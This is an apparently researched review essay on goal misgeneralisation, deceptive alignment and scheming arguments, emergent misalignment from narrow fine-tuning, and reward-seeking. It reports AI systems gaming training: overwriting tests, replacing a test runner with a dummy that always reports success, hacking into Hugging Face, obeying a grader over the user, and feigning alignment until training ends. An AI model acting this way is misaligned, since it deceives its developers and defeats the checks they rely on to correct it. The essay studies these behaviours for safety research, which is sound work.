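The best-known experiments on misgeneralised goals date from 2021 and 2022 and used small networks trained by reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the platform game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past obstacles and enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

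They then trained further agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. When just 2% of levels were like this, agents missed the coin much less often, and a larger share helped further. The agents mostly learned to go for the coin, although they could have learned some odd rule that fitted only these few levels.

Success rates alone can make a proxy objective hard to detect. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the original experiment, the standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because an agent that runs through a level often hits the coin by accident. The small difference could have come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from partly aiming for the coin.

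Langosco and colleagues also found two proxies in one agent. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let the agent pass through this wall, the actor kept running right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, moving past the point where the critic's estimate was highest. This result fits poorly with the idea that a single learned objective controls the agent's behaviour.

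In the game Keys and Chests, the agent needs a key to open each chest, and only chests give reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests by the same ratio instead, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Keys may have been an easier goal to learn because the agent encountered them more often than it received a reward.

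Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game with apples, monsters and protective shields. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include periods without monsters, hardly did this.

These experiments show that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur by chance. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate learned optimisers. An agent could run right or collect keys without searching through plans.

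### Training by minimax regret

A later experiment tested how rare the informative levels can be. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels with training in which an adversary chooses levels that expose the agent's mistakes. The adversary looks for high *regret*, the difference between the best possible expected reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. If $V(\pi,\ell)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\ell$, then

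$$\text{regret}(\pi,\ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\ell) - V(\pi,\ell)$$

An adversary that only tried to minimise reward could choose mazes in which the cheese is impossible to reach. An adversary that maximises regret ignores those mazes, because no agent could do better in them and the regret is therefore zero. But if the agent always goes to the corner, its regret is high in any maze where it could have reached cheese somewhere else.

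Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels distinguish the proxy from the true goal. A policy that always pursues the proxy then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training is only guaranteed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at the proxy. Suppose also that a fraction $\beta$ of levels in later use distinguish the goals, and that a policy pursuing the proxy can lose more than $C$ in each. The researchers prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best training score can then lose more than $\beta C$ on average in later use. For example, if 1% of training levels distinguish the goals and training gets within 0.02 of the best score, it may stop at the proxy. If 90% of later levels distinguish the goals and the agent loses more than 0.8 in each by pursuing the proxy, its average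 loss is more than 0.72 out of a possible 1.

A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable worst-case regret can't fail in this way. If the agent can see the whole level, the lowest achievable regret is zero, so its average loss is at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen. This bound doesn't cover situations that the adversary couldn't generate. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in rare levels, where developers are least likely to have checked it.

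The researchers tested both methods in three maze games. Under ordinary training, agents in two of the games kept pursuing the proxy until it differed from the true goal in about 10% of training levels. In the third game, which had cheese on a dish, 1% was enough. Training for much longer made agents in that game only slightly more robust, so it was a poor substitute for training on levels where the two goals differed.

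In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels distinguished the goals. The best method combined exact calculations of the best possible reward with an adversary that could edit levels. It worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, the lowest nonzero proportion tested. When the edits could create distinguishing levels, agents could learn the true goal even if the original training levels contained none.

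Exact regret can rarely be calculated in practice. When the editing adversary had to estimate the best possible reward from earlier attempts, training with it worked less well than ordinary training on Keys and Chests. Agents seldom earned a high reward by chance in levels with few chests, so earlier attempts gave the adversary a poor estimate of how badly they were doing. The researchers hope that more capable AI systems will also make better adversaries. For this to work, an adversary would need to improve at finding an agent's mistakes at least as quickly as the agent improves at its task.

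### Two effects of diversity

Task diversity favours general algorithms, which can make a proxy more dangerous, but it can also rule out proxies. These effects often come from different kinds of variety. CoinRun's varied layouts made agents good at new levels but did not teach them to seek the coin. Moving the coin in a few levels corrected their goal without making the game much more varied.

The riskiest training would therefore vary everything that matters for skill but leave some correlate of success unchanged. A developer could do this by accident. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic that its user likes to meet friends in restaurants. Its training could have included thousands of users, restaurants and kinds of request, but no pandemic. The assistant might then keep booking tables during the pandemic, and even mislead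 the user about the risk of infection, because "meet in restaurants" and "meet wherever the user prefers" had always led to the same bookings in training.

Many such features stay fixed throughout training, including the absence of a major world war. Developers can't list them all in advance, and even if they could, they would still have to simulate each change. Varying a feature only partly may not be enough either. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the corner of the maze, agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

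Training on more varied tasks weakens the correlation between a proxy and reward only if some of the tasks break it, so some proxies may even get stronger as variety increases. Ngo and colleagues note that many real-world tasks require an agent to acquire resources. If a developer adds a hundred unrelated tasks and money helps with all of them, the link between money and reward becomes more reliable. The same applies to other goals that work across tasks, such as pleasing whoever gives the reward.

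Hubinger and colleagues suggest that adversarial training could help by finding situations in which every simpler objective fails, but they expect this to get exponentially harder as the base objective gets more complex. An objective that takes 10 bits to describe has about a thousand possible competitors with shorter descriptions, and one that takes 100 bits has about $10^{30}$. But a single situation can rule out many competitors, so an adversary might need far fewer situations than there are competitors. If each situation eliminated half of the remaining competitors, about 100 would be enough even for the longer objective, though finding them would be hard.

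### Knowing the objective and having it

Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible that enough training on sufficiently diverse tasks will force a learned optimiser to represent the base objective fully. If every proxy fails somewhere in training, a system that keeps scoring well has to model what earns the score. But representing the base objective doesn't require the system to optimise for it.

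One possibility is *internalisation*, where training changes the system's own objective until it matches the base objective. The base objective could also become part of the system's knowledge about the world, much as a student can know what an examiner wants without caring about the subject. The system's own objective might then be to pursue whatever it understands the base objective to be, which Hubinger and colleagues call corrigible alignment.

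If the system keeps a different objective and scores well only to avoid being changed, they call it *deceptive alignment*. Their example is an agent that can walk to corner A or corner B of a small grid. Training rewards A, but the agent's own objective is to reach B as often as possible. It makes five trips, and training can change its objective after each of the first two but not later. If it goes to B on the first trip, training changes its objective and it goes to A on the other four, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. An agent that knows all this will therefore go to A as long as training can still change it.

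Deceptive alignment requires three conditions. The agent must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights, it must know roughly what training is selecting it for, and it must expect the selection to end. Without the first condition, it has nothing to gain by waiting for the selection to end. The agents in the maze and coin experiments were far too simple to meet the second. Language models can read about machine learning, and Ngo and colleagues found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions on topics such as its own architecture and training. The first condition is harder to establish. Hubinger and colleagues think that such objectives are most likely to arise where training itself rewards planning across episodes.

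They give several reasons why a system that meets the conditions might become deceptive before it internalises the base objective. The system can learn what the base objective is from its inputs, perhaps faster than gradient descent can change the system's own objective in small steps. Once it behaves well for strategic reasons, its objective hardly affects its score, so training does little to correct that objective. And a system that can look up the base objective in its environment doesn't need to store a full description of it.

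The last reason supports corrigible alignment equally well. A deceptive system has to do extra work, because it must look for opportunities to stop cooperating while also doing its task. A penalty on computing time would therefore favour a system that has the right objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this extra work may be small compared with a hard task, and they call their analysis speculative.

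### Counting possible goals

Another argument for expecting deception is that many goals could lead to it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the case for "schemers", AI systems that do well in training to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since power would help with most of them, while a system that does well for other reasons needs a fairly specific goal. In the strict version of this *counting argument*, schemers outnumber the other possible models that score well, so training will probably find one. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless something in training prevents it.

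Carlsmith thinks much of the overall case for expecting schemers depends on this kind of reasoning. A related argument is that a simplicity bias would favour schemers because they can have very simple goals. He finds this less persuasive because the savings in complexity seem small.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. A huge number of functions fit those sums, and almost all of them give wrong answers to the rest, but the network learned to add. In other experiments, researchers deliberately rewarded an image classifier for failing on new examples, and found networks with nearly perfect training scores that did no better than chance on new images. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks and still reached 98.5% accuracy.

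We therefore learn little from the number of possible outcomes unless we know how likely training is to reach each one. In the discussion under the essay, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended versions of the argument that take this into account. They argued that we should count the programs or weight settings that produce a behaviour, and that a simple behaviour has more of them. If the network has room for 20 bits, a program that needs only 10 leaves the other 10 free, so it can be written in 1,024 ways, while a program that needs all 20 can be written in only one. This count predicts that a network will learn to add, because the rule for addition is much shorter than a long list of arbitrary answers.

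A rough calculation shows what this version of the argument depends on. Suppose that specifying the intended goal takes $h$ bits and that scheming takes $s$ extra bits of machinery, but works for any goal. The goal of a schemer can then be left blank and filled in at random, so it adds nothing to the length. If everything else is equal,

$$\frac{\text{ways to be a schemer}}{\text{ways to have the intended goal}} \approx 2^{\,h-s}$$

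With $h = 30$ and $s = 20$, the calculation favours schemers by about a thousand to one. But a model that already understands what its developers want might need only 10 bits to point to that knowledge, which would favour the intended goal by the same margin. A model that can already plan and deceive for other reasons would need few extra bits to scheme, which favours schemers again. Nobody knows $h$ or $s$ for a real network. The calculation also ignores computing time and assumes that training favours short programs. Belrose and Pope criticise simplicity arguments of this kind on the grounds that it isn't clear which notion of simplicity, if any, matters in training.

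*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show that even the choice of what to count can change a probability. The paradox asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is one third if the chord's two ends are chosen at random, one quarter if its midpoint is chosen at random, and one half if its distance along a radius is chosen at random. "A random goal" is at least as ambiguous, so the estimated probability that a learner acquires a proxy goal can also depend on how goals are counted.

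A critic of the post replied that goals friendly to people would be a tiny fraction of the total on almost any reasonable measure. The post's author answered that perhaps very few of the possible genomes for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet selection has produced legs many times. The author still regards counting arguments as some evidence, whereas Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. They seem too confident. Showing that an argument for scheming is weak doesn't show that scheming is very unlikely, and their positive evidence against it is mostly brief remarks about what is easy for networks to learn.

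Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network has a separate slot for its goal, which training could fill with almost anything. They argue that a network does better when it adapts all of its machinery to the tasks it faces than when it keeps its goal separate. On their view, a goal is just a convenient description of a pattern of behaviour, so a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goal in every sense that matters. The Sokoban planner partly supports them, since some of its preferences lie in how quickly paths grow and not in a stored objective. But redefining goals doesn't settle the dispute over whether a system will behave well in situations nobody has tested.

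One commenter on their essay cited CoinRun as evidence against the counting argument, because training on a few levels with moved coins taught agents the intended goal even though many other rules would also have fitted. This is good evidence about ordinary proxies, which lower the score once training includes a situation that exposes them. Another commenter pointed out that a schemer would give the right answers during training whatever its goal was. Moving the coin would then not expose that goal, and even an adversary searching for regret would find none until the schemer judged that it was no longer in training.

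## Narrow fine-tuning of models that are already general

The game-playing agents and small transformers in earlier experiments mostly started from random weights, so anything general in them had to come from the training under study. Developers of large language models instead *pretrain* them to predict text on almost every subject, then *fine-tune* them by adjusting the weights further on a much smaller set of examples or tasks. Before anyone fine-tunes a model on medical questions, it can already discuss medicine and imitate both careful doctors and quacks.

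Narrow training can therefore strengthen a general algorithm that already exists instead of building one. A few thousand examples are far too few to teach an untrained network to reason, but they can change how a pretrained model behaves on every subject. The theoretical arguments about which solution is simplest still apply, but simplicity now depends on what the model learned in pretraining. A disposition that would take a long description to specify from scratch may take only a very short one to select in a pretrained model.

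### A general system against a specialised one

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a report by OpenAI, compares two systems built from reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. To make the first, o1-ioi, OpenAI further trained its model o1 on programming problems and added a hand-designed procedure for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. The procedure grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs.

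The second system, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and used no procedure specific to the contest. OpenAI sampled 1,024 attempts at each problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. The table gives ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and scores on the six problems of the 2024 olympiad, where a gold medal required about 360 points.

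| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024, 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi, without the full selection procedure | 1807 | 156 (random selection) |
| o1-ioi, with the full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

During training, o3 learned to do some of what people had built by hand for o1-ioi. On problems where answers were hard to check, it often wrote a slow program that tried every possibility, then compared that program's outputs with those of its fast program on small cases.

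o3 also had more training, and the version that attempted the olympiad problems had newer data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality. Specialisation did raise o1's rating by more than 500 points. The comparison is better evidence that developers can overtake a specialised system by improving the general model underneath it. Specialised procedures can still improve a general model's performance. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a hand-designed scheme of sampling, grouping and ranking to reach gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

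### From card games to mathematics

Other researchers have trained a general model on one narrow activity and tested it on something else. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. Each model played against itself, and the reward depended only on the result of the game. They then gave the models eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The table shows the average scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about 4 billion weights.

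| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Imitating a larger model's games, poker only | 37.4 |
| Imitating a larger model's games, all three | 39.7 |
| Self-play, poker only | 43.4 |
| Self-play, all three games | 44.5 |

Poker alone produced 9.4 of the 10.5 points gained by self-play. A three-card game can't teach algebra, so the mathematical knowledge must have come from pretraining. Liu and colleagues found habits in the models' written reasoning that are useful in both poker and mathematics, such as working through cases one at a time and calculating expected values.

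Training on the same games could also produce models that don't reason. The training method subtracts the average result for each game and player role from the reward, so that a model doesn't get credit for the advantage of moving first. Without this correction, the models began to leave their reasoning blank after about 200 training steps, and the transfer disappeared. Training against a fixed opponent also failed, because models could learn to exploit that opponent's weaknesses.

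Two other projects report similar transfer. *Play to Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on visual games improved performance on math problems with pictures and on questions from several academic subjects. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), an agent trained on Minesweeper improved with practice at a different game, FrozenLake, although its weights no longer changed. An agent trained on FrozenLake did the same on Minesweeper.

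Higher scores do not establish that training has added a new ability. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning of this kind mostly makes a model's existing abilities more reliable. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts, so it already has the ability in some sense. Training could then raise its success rate to 60% without adding any new skill. In OpenAI's results, for example, o1-ioi's score rose from 213 to 362 points without any selection procedure when it could make 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50. It had already written programs good enough for a gold medal, but it couldn't reliably pick them out.

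In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2 points, while Qwen3-8B-Base gained 10.1. This fits Yue's view, since earlier fine-tuning may have left fewer abilities to bring out in the Llama model, but the two models also differ in other ways.

In practice, a more reliable ability can be hard to distinguish from a new one. If a proof takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it completes about one proof in a thousand. At 95% per step, it completes 60%. But the distinction is important for understanding what training selects. If training on poker mainly makes existing reasoning more reliable, the generality comes from the wide variety of text in pretraining, and the result is not evidence that training on a single game builds a general learner.

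### From bad code to bad character

Narrow training can also change the goals a model appears to pursue. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

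The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues ran a control experiment with almost the same code, but with requests saying it was for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change, which seems to depend on the kind of author who would secretly give such code to an unsuspecting user.

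In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice.

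Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by training the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that gave high scores to inaccurate answers. A score contains far less information than a written example, so it can hardly describe a whole personality. They concluded that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. After this training, some of the model's chains of thought included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona.

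The team looked for such a representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many separate features. One feature, which they called the toxic persona, was most active on pretraining text quoting morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate the kinds who would give such advice, including in their other behaviour.

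Nadaf tested whether this structure exists before fine-tuning, in one model with 14 billion weights. He gave the unmodified model the same responses twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. Blocking these differences throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice cut the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model produced a rate of up to 45.4%. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn that behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned.

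Emergent misalignment can also affect *reward models*, the networks that many developers use to rate answers when training other models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a reward model on 1,000 harmful comparisons from one domain reversed its preferences in seven others. If a developer trained a new model on this reward model's ratings, the base objective itself would be bad. This is outer misalignment, and it would occur even if the new model pursued that objective faithfully.

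### Training the narrow solution on purpose

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could learn to behave badly in general. Both solutions fit the examples equally well, just as "the exit" and "the green mark" fitted the same mazes. Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained models to adopt each solution and compared them in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*.

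Their first measure was efficiency, meaning how far the weights must move from their original values to produce the behaviour. This distance is $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert$, where $\theta_0$ is the original list of weights and $\theta$ is the new one. Their second measure was stability. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, summarise the result as showing that general misalignment needs smaller weight changes and is the more stable solution.

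The narrow version might need a larger change because a model that gives bad advice only about medicine must both change its advice and distinguish medical questions from others. Suppose the first change has length 3, the second has length 2, and they are at right angles in the space of weights. The general solution then has length 3 and the narrow one $\sqrt{3^2+2^2}\approx 3.6$. If every training question is about medicine, the second change doesn't improve the score. Training that favours small changes will therefore tend to leave it out, much as weight decay favoured the more efficient circuit in the grokking experiments.

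One way to keep a model narrow is to penalise it for departing from its original behaviour. The loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{examples}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the new model's predictions differ from the old model's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Soligo and colleagues found that this suppressed general misalignment, but that a little further training without the penalty brought it back. The narrow solution was therefore available, but it didn't last once the pressure holding it in place was gone.

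Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also looked for a better solution, changing only the learning-rate schedule. They tried 29 schedules on one model and one domain, and report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that none gave both an equally low training loss and better behaviour on general questions. This is weak evidence that narrow solutions are hard to reach because, as they acknowledge, the schedules may all have led to much the same solution.

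### What a few ordinary examples do

Kaczér and colleagues compared ways to prevent general misalignment while still letting a model learn the narrow task. One was the penalty above. Another was to mix in harmless conversations equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data, choosing those to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from a model with 7 billion weights. Each figure comes from a single training run.

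| Bad advice in training | Method | General questions | Questions in the same field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Medical | Penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Medical | Added conversations | 1.5% | 52.4% |
| Legal | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Legal | Penalty | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| Legal | Added conversations | 0.8% | 21.7% |

After ordinary fine-tuning on legal advice, the model misbehaved at least as often on general questions as on legal ones. The penalty made it better behaved everywhere, but also kept it from fully learning the narrow task. Adding harmless conversations nearly eliminated general misbehaviour without affecting what the model learned about law or medicine.

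This resembles the CoinRun experiments, in which moving the coin in only 2% of levels made a large difference. In both cases, a small share of examples ruled out a solution that fit the rest of the data. The narrow solution may therefore be hard to learn mainly when nothing in the training data favors it.

But a model that passes tests on general questions may not have learned a narrow behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on various mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even the model trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate rose to 25% when they told it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, although the questions still had nothing to do with programming.

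They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These models had learned something between the two solutions. They misbehaved on many subjects, but only when a cue from training was present.

Later training on good examples can leave such triggers in place. Wang and colleagues found that 35 steps of training on secure code almost completely removed misalignment from a model they had fine-tuned on insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models could still misbehave in response to code-like prompts after training on 10,000 harmless conversations.

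Triggers may form even without a mix of good and bad training data. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three families of models on harmful examples that all contained a trigger, with no harmless data for contrast. The models still misbehaved mostly when the trigger was present. A model can therefore tie a broad change in character to an incidental feature of its training data, even when every example has that feature.

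### How general the change is

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the fine-tuning data. The term "evil persona" suggests instead a single switch that affects every answer equally. The researchers measured the distance of 822 prompts from the data using the original model's activations, so the measurement didn't depend on the fine-tuning itself. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no consistent relationship of this kind when they simply told the original models to act evil.

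The researchers also found that writing the same content as computer code, rather than as requests for advice, reduced the resulting misalignment by about half on average. They then compared the directions in which fine-tuning had shifted the models' activations. The directions for a model trained on medical advice and one trained on financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0). The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model increased its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

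This seems to conflict with Nadaf's finding of a single structure common to code and three other domains, but he found it in the original model, whereas Li and colleagues compared models after fine-tuning. The published fine-tuned models that Nadaf used were all trained on advice, and models trained on advice also resembled one another in Li and colleagues' experiments. Pretraining may supply a common representation of reckless people, while different fine-tuning datasets change the model in different ways.

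Some of the reported effects may come from superficial properties of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found at first that a small number of good examples permanently cured misaligned models, but this depended largely on response length. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that longer test prompts also substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment, which explains much of the disagreement over whether adding harmless data works.

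There is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning on narrow data can make a model behave harmfully on distant subjects, but weaker evidence that it gives the model one motive that governs everything it does. An average score over a handful of questions can't distinguish a change that weakens as questions get further from the training data from one that depends on a cue.

### Learning to cheat without turning evil

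Training a model to misbehave doesn't always change its character. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks where the models could score well by cheating. The models found many ways to cheat, such as overwriting the tests or printing the expected answers. In one environment, where the researchers thought no single trick would always work, GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success, often writing "let's cheat" first.

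Both models also cheated more in unfamiliar environments, including a chess game against a strong engine. But they showed essentially no misalignment on Betley and colleagues' questions, and training didn't make them worse on six tests of behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. The researchers tried to provoke misalignment by telling the models during training that cheating was evil and that they must never do it. The models soon went back to cheating, but the tests still showed no change in their character.

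Fine-tuning the models on written examples of bad behaviour did produce emergent misalignment, so they weren't immune to it. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that reinforcement learning taught them a set of tricks rather than a general disposition. The models did well where a familiar trick worked, but often gave up after one attempt in new environments. In a maze task, they could have found and exploited the file that calculated the reward, but they seldom looked for it.

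The variety of the hacks may have mattered. A model that can always succeed with one trick might learn something like "I am a cheater", while a model that needs many tricks might learn each in its own context. Nadaf's results suggest the opposite, since spreading a fixed amount of bad advice over four domains produced more broad misalignment than he could explain by adding up the effects of each domain. But his experiment varied the subject and kept the advice bad throughout, whereas the hacks varied within programming. Yudelson and Ivanov also think their training may have been too short or too weak.

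They trained without first giving the models documents about reward hacking. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did supply such documents before reinforcement learning, and found strong and consistent misalignment. The model may have learned from the documents to treat separate tricks as signs of one bad character. Wang and colleagues' results fall between these two. Their models learned to cheat on real programming tasks and scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Whether models that learn many hacks eventually learn to seek reward itself is a separate question from whether they turn malicious.

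### Good traits also spread

If training on bad advice about cars can make a model behave worse in general, training on good behaviour in one field might make it behave better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations that put pressure on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. For example, a user might push the model to overstate a scientific conclusion. They mixed a small amount of this data into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training without it.

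The model with the added data did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered deception, reward hacking and harmful advice, among other things. Many of these benchmarks used different tasks and grading methods from those in training. When the added data included only conversations about health, the model still improved on tests of reward hacking and deception outside health. It also improved on health when the added data excluded health and science.

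The traits also persisted to some extent when the team tried to undo them. Prompts that told the model to take on a harmful persona had less effect on it than on the comparison model, although both responded equally well to prompts asking for more helpful answers. The team then took a model that had received the beneficial training and fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. It became somewhat worse at answering health questions, but its behaviour in other areas deteriorated much less than that of a model with no reinforcement learning. Because the second model lacked both the beneficial training and reinforcement learning of any kind, the researchers can't yet tell how much of the resistance came from the beneficial traits and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

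These results suggest that the spread of a motive is not dangerous in itself. A narrow set of examples does not specify how widely a behaviour should apply, and a broad disposition that the model already represents can be easier to learn than a narrow one. That disposition may be recklessness or honesty, depending on what pretraining associates with the examples. Developers who want a change to stay narrow need examples of behaviour that should stay the same. Those who want good behaviour to spread need tests with unfamiliar cues as well as unfamiliar subjects, because Dubiński and colleagues' models looked harmless until a prompt resembled their training data.

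## Reward-seeking as a strategy that works across training environments

Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned many separate ways to cheat on programming tasks. A single habit, *reward-seeking*, could replace all of them. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader will reward and then does it, whether or not the designers intended it. The *grader* is whatever scores the model's work, such as a set of automatic tests or another model.

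Reward-seeking has become the main test case for the claim that varied training favours general strategies. Knowing how to speed up a database query helps in a few training environments, but asking what the grader checks can help in all of them. However, *Physics of RL*, a 2026 LessWrong post, notes that a model could in principle memorise good actions for every training environment without ever representing reward. This is therefore another case of a general algorithm competing with stored answers, except that here the general strategy is also a motive.

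### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward through actions that the designers did not intend. Alex Meinke, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, often meets people who confuse it with reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives examples of each occurring with and without the other.

| | Reward hacking | No reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
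| Reward-seeking | A model writes the expected test answers into its program because it concludes that this will score better | A model considers doing so, expects a grader to catch it, and solves the task properly |
| No reward-seeking | An agent in a boat-racing game spins in circles, which earns it points | A model solves the task properly without thinking about its score |

The boat agent had no concept of a grader; training had reinforced its circling. The model that expects to be caught behaves as its developers want, but only because it predicts that the grader will notice bad behaviour. If it later predicts that nobody is checking, or that the check is easy to fool, it has no reason to keep behaving well.

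Meinke thinks current models are fairly consistently reward-seeking, and cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. Training surely never rewarded that particular action, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects other signs of reward-seeking in several developers' models. In one transcript, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 from partway through training for an odd number, while text attached to the request described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the user to satisfy the grader. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.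 Suppressing Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation apparently helped it score.

Reward-seeking can vary with context. A model might think hard about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training but just try to please the user in ordinary conversation. Højmark and colleagues therefore measure reward-seeking over a particular range of inputs rather than treating it as something a model either has or lacks.

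### Selection among motives

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives the usual explanation of why training would produce reward-seeking. In this model, a pattern of thought becomes more common to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes training to select that pattern. Patterns also differ in how likely they were to appear in the first place, much like prior probabilities in statistics.

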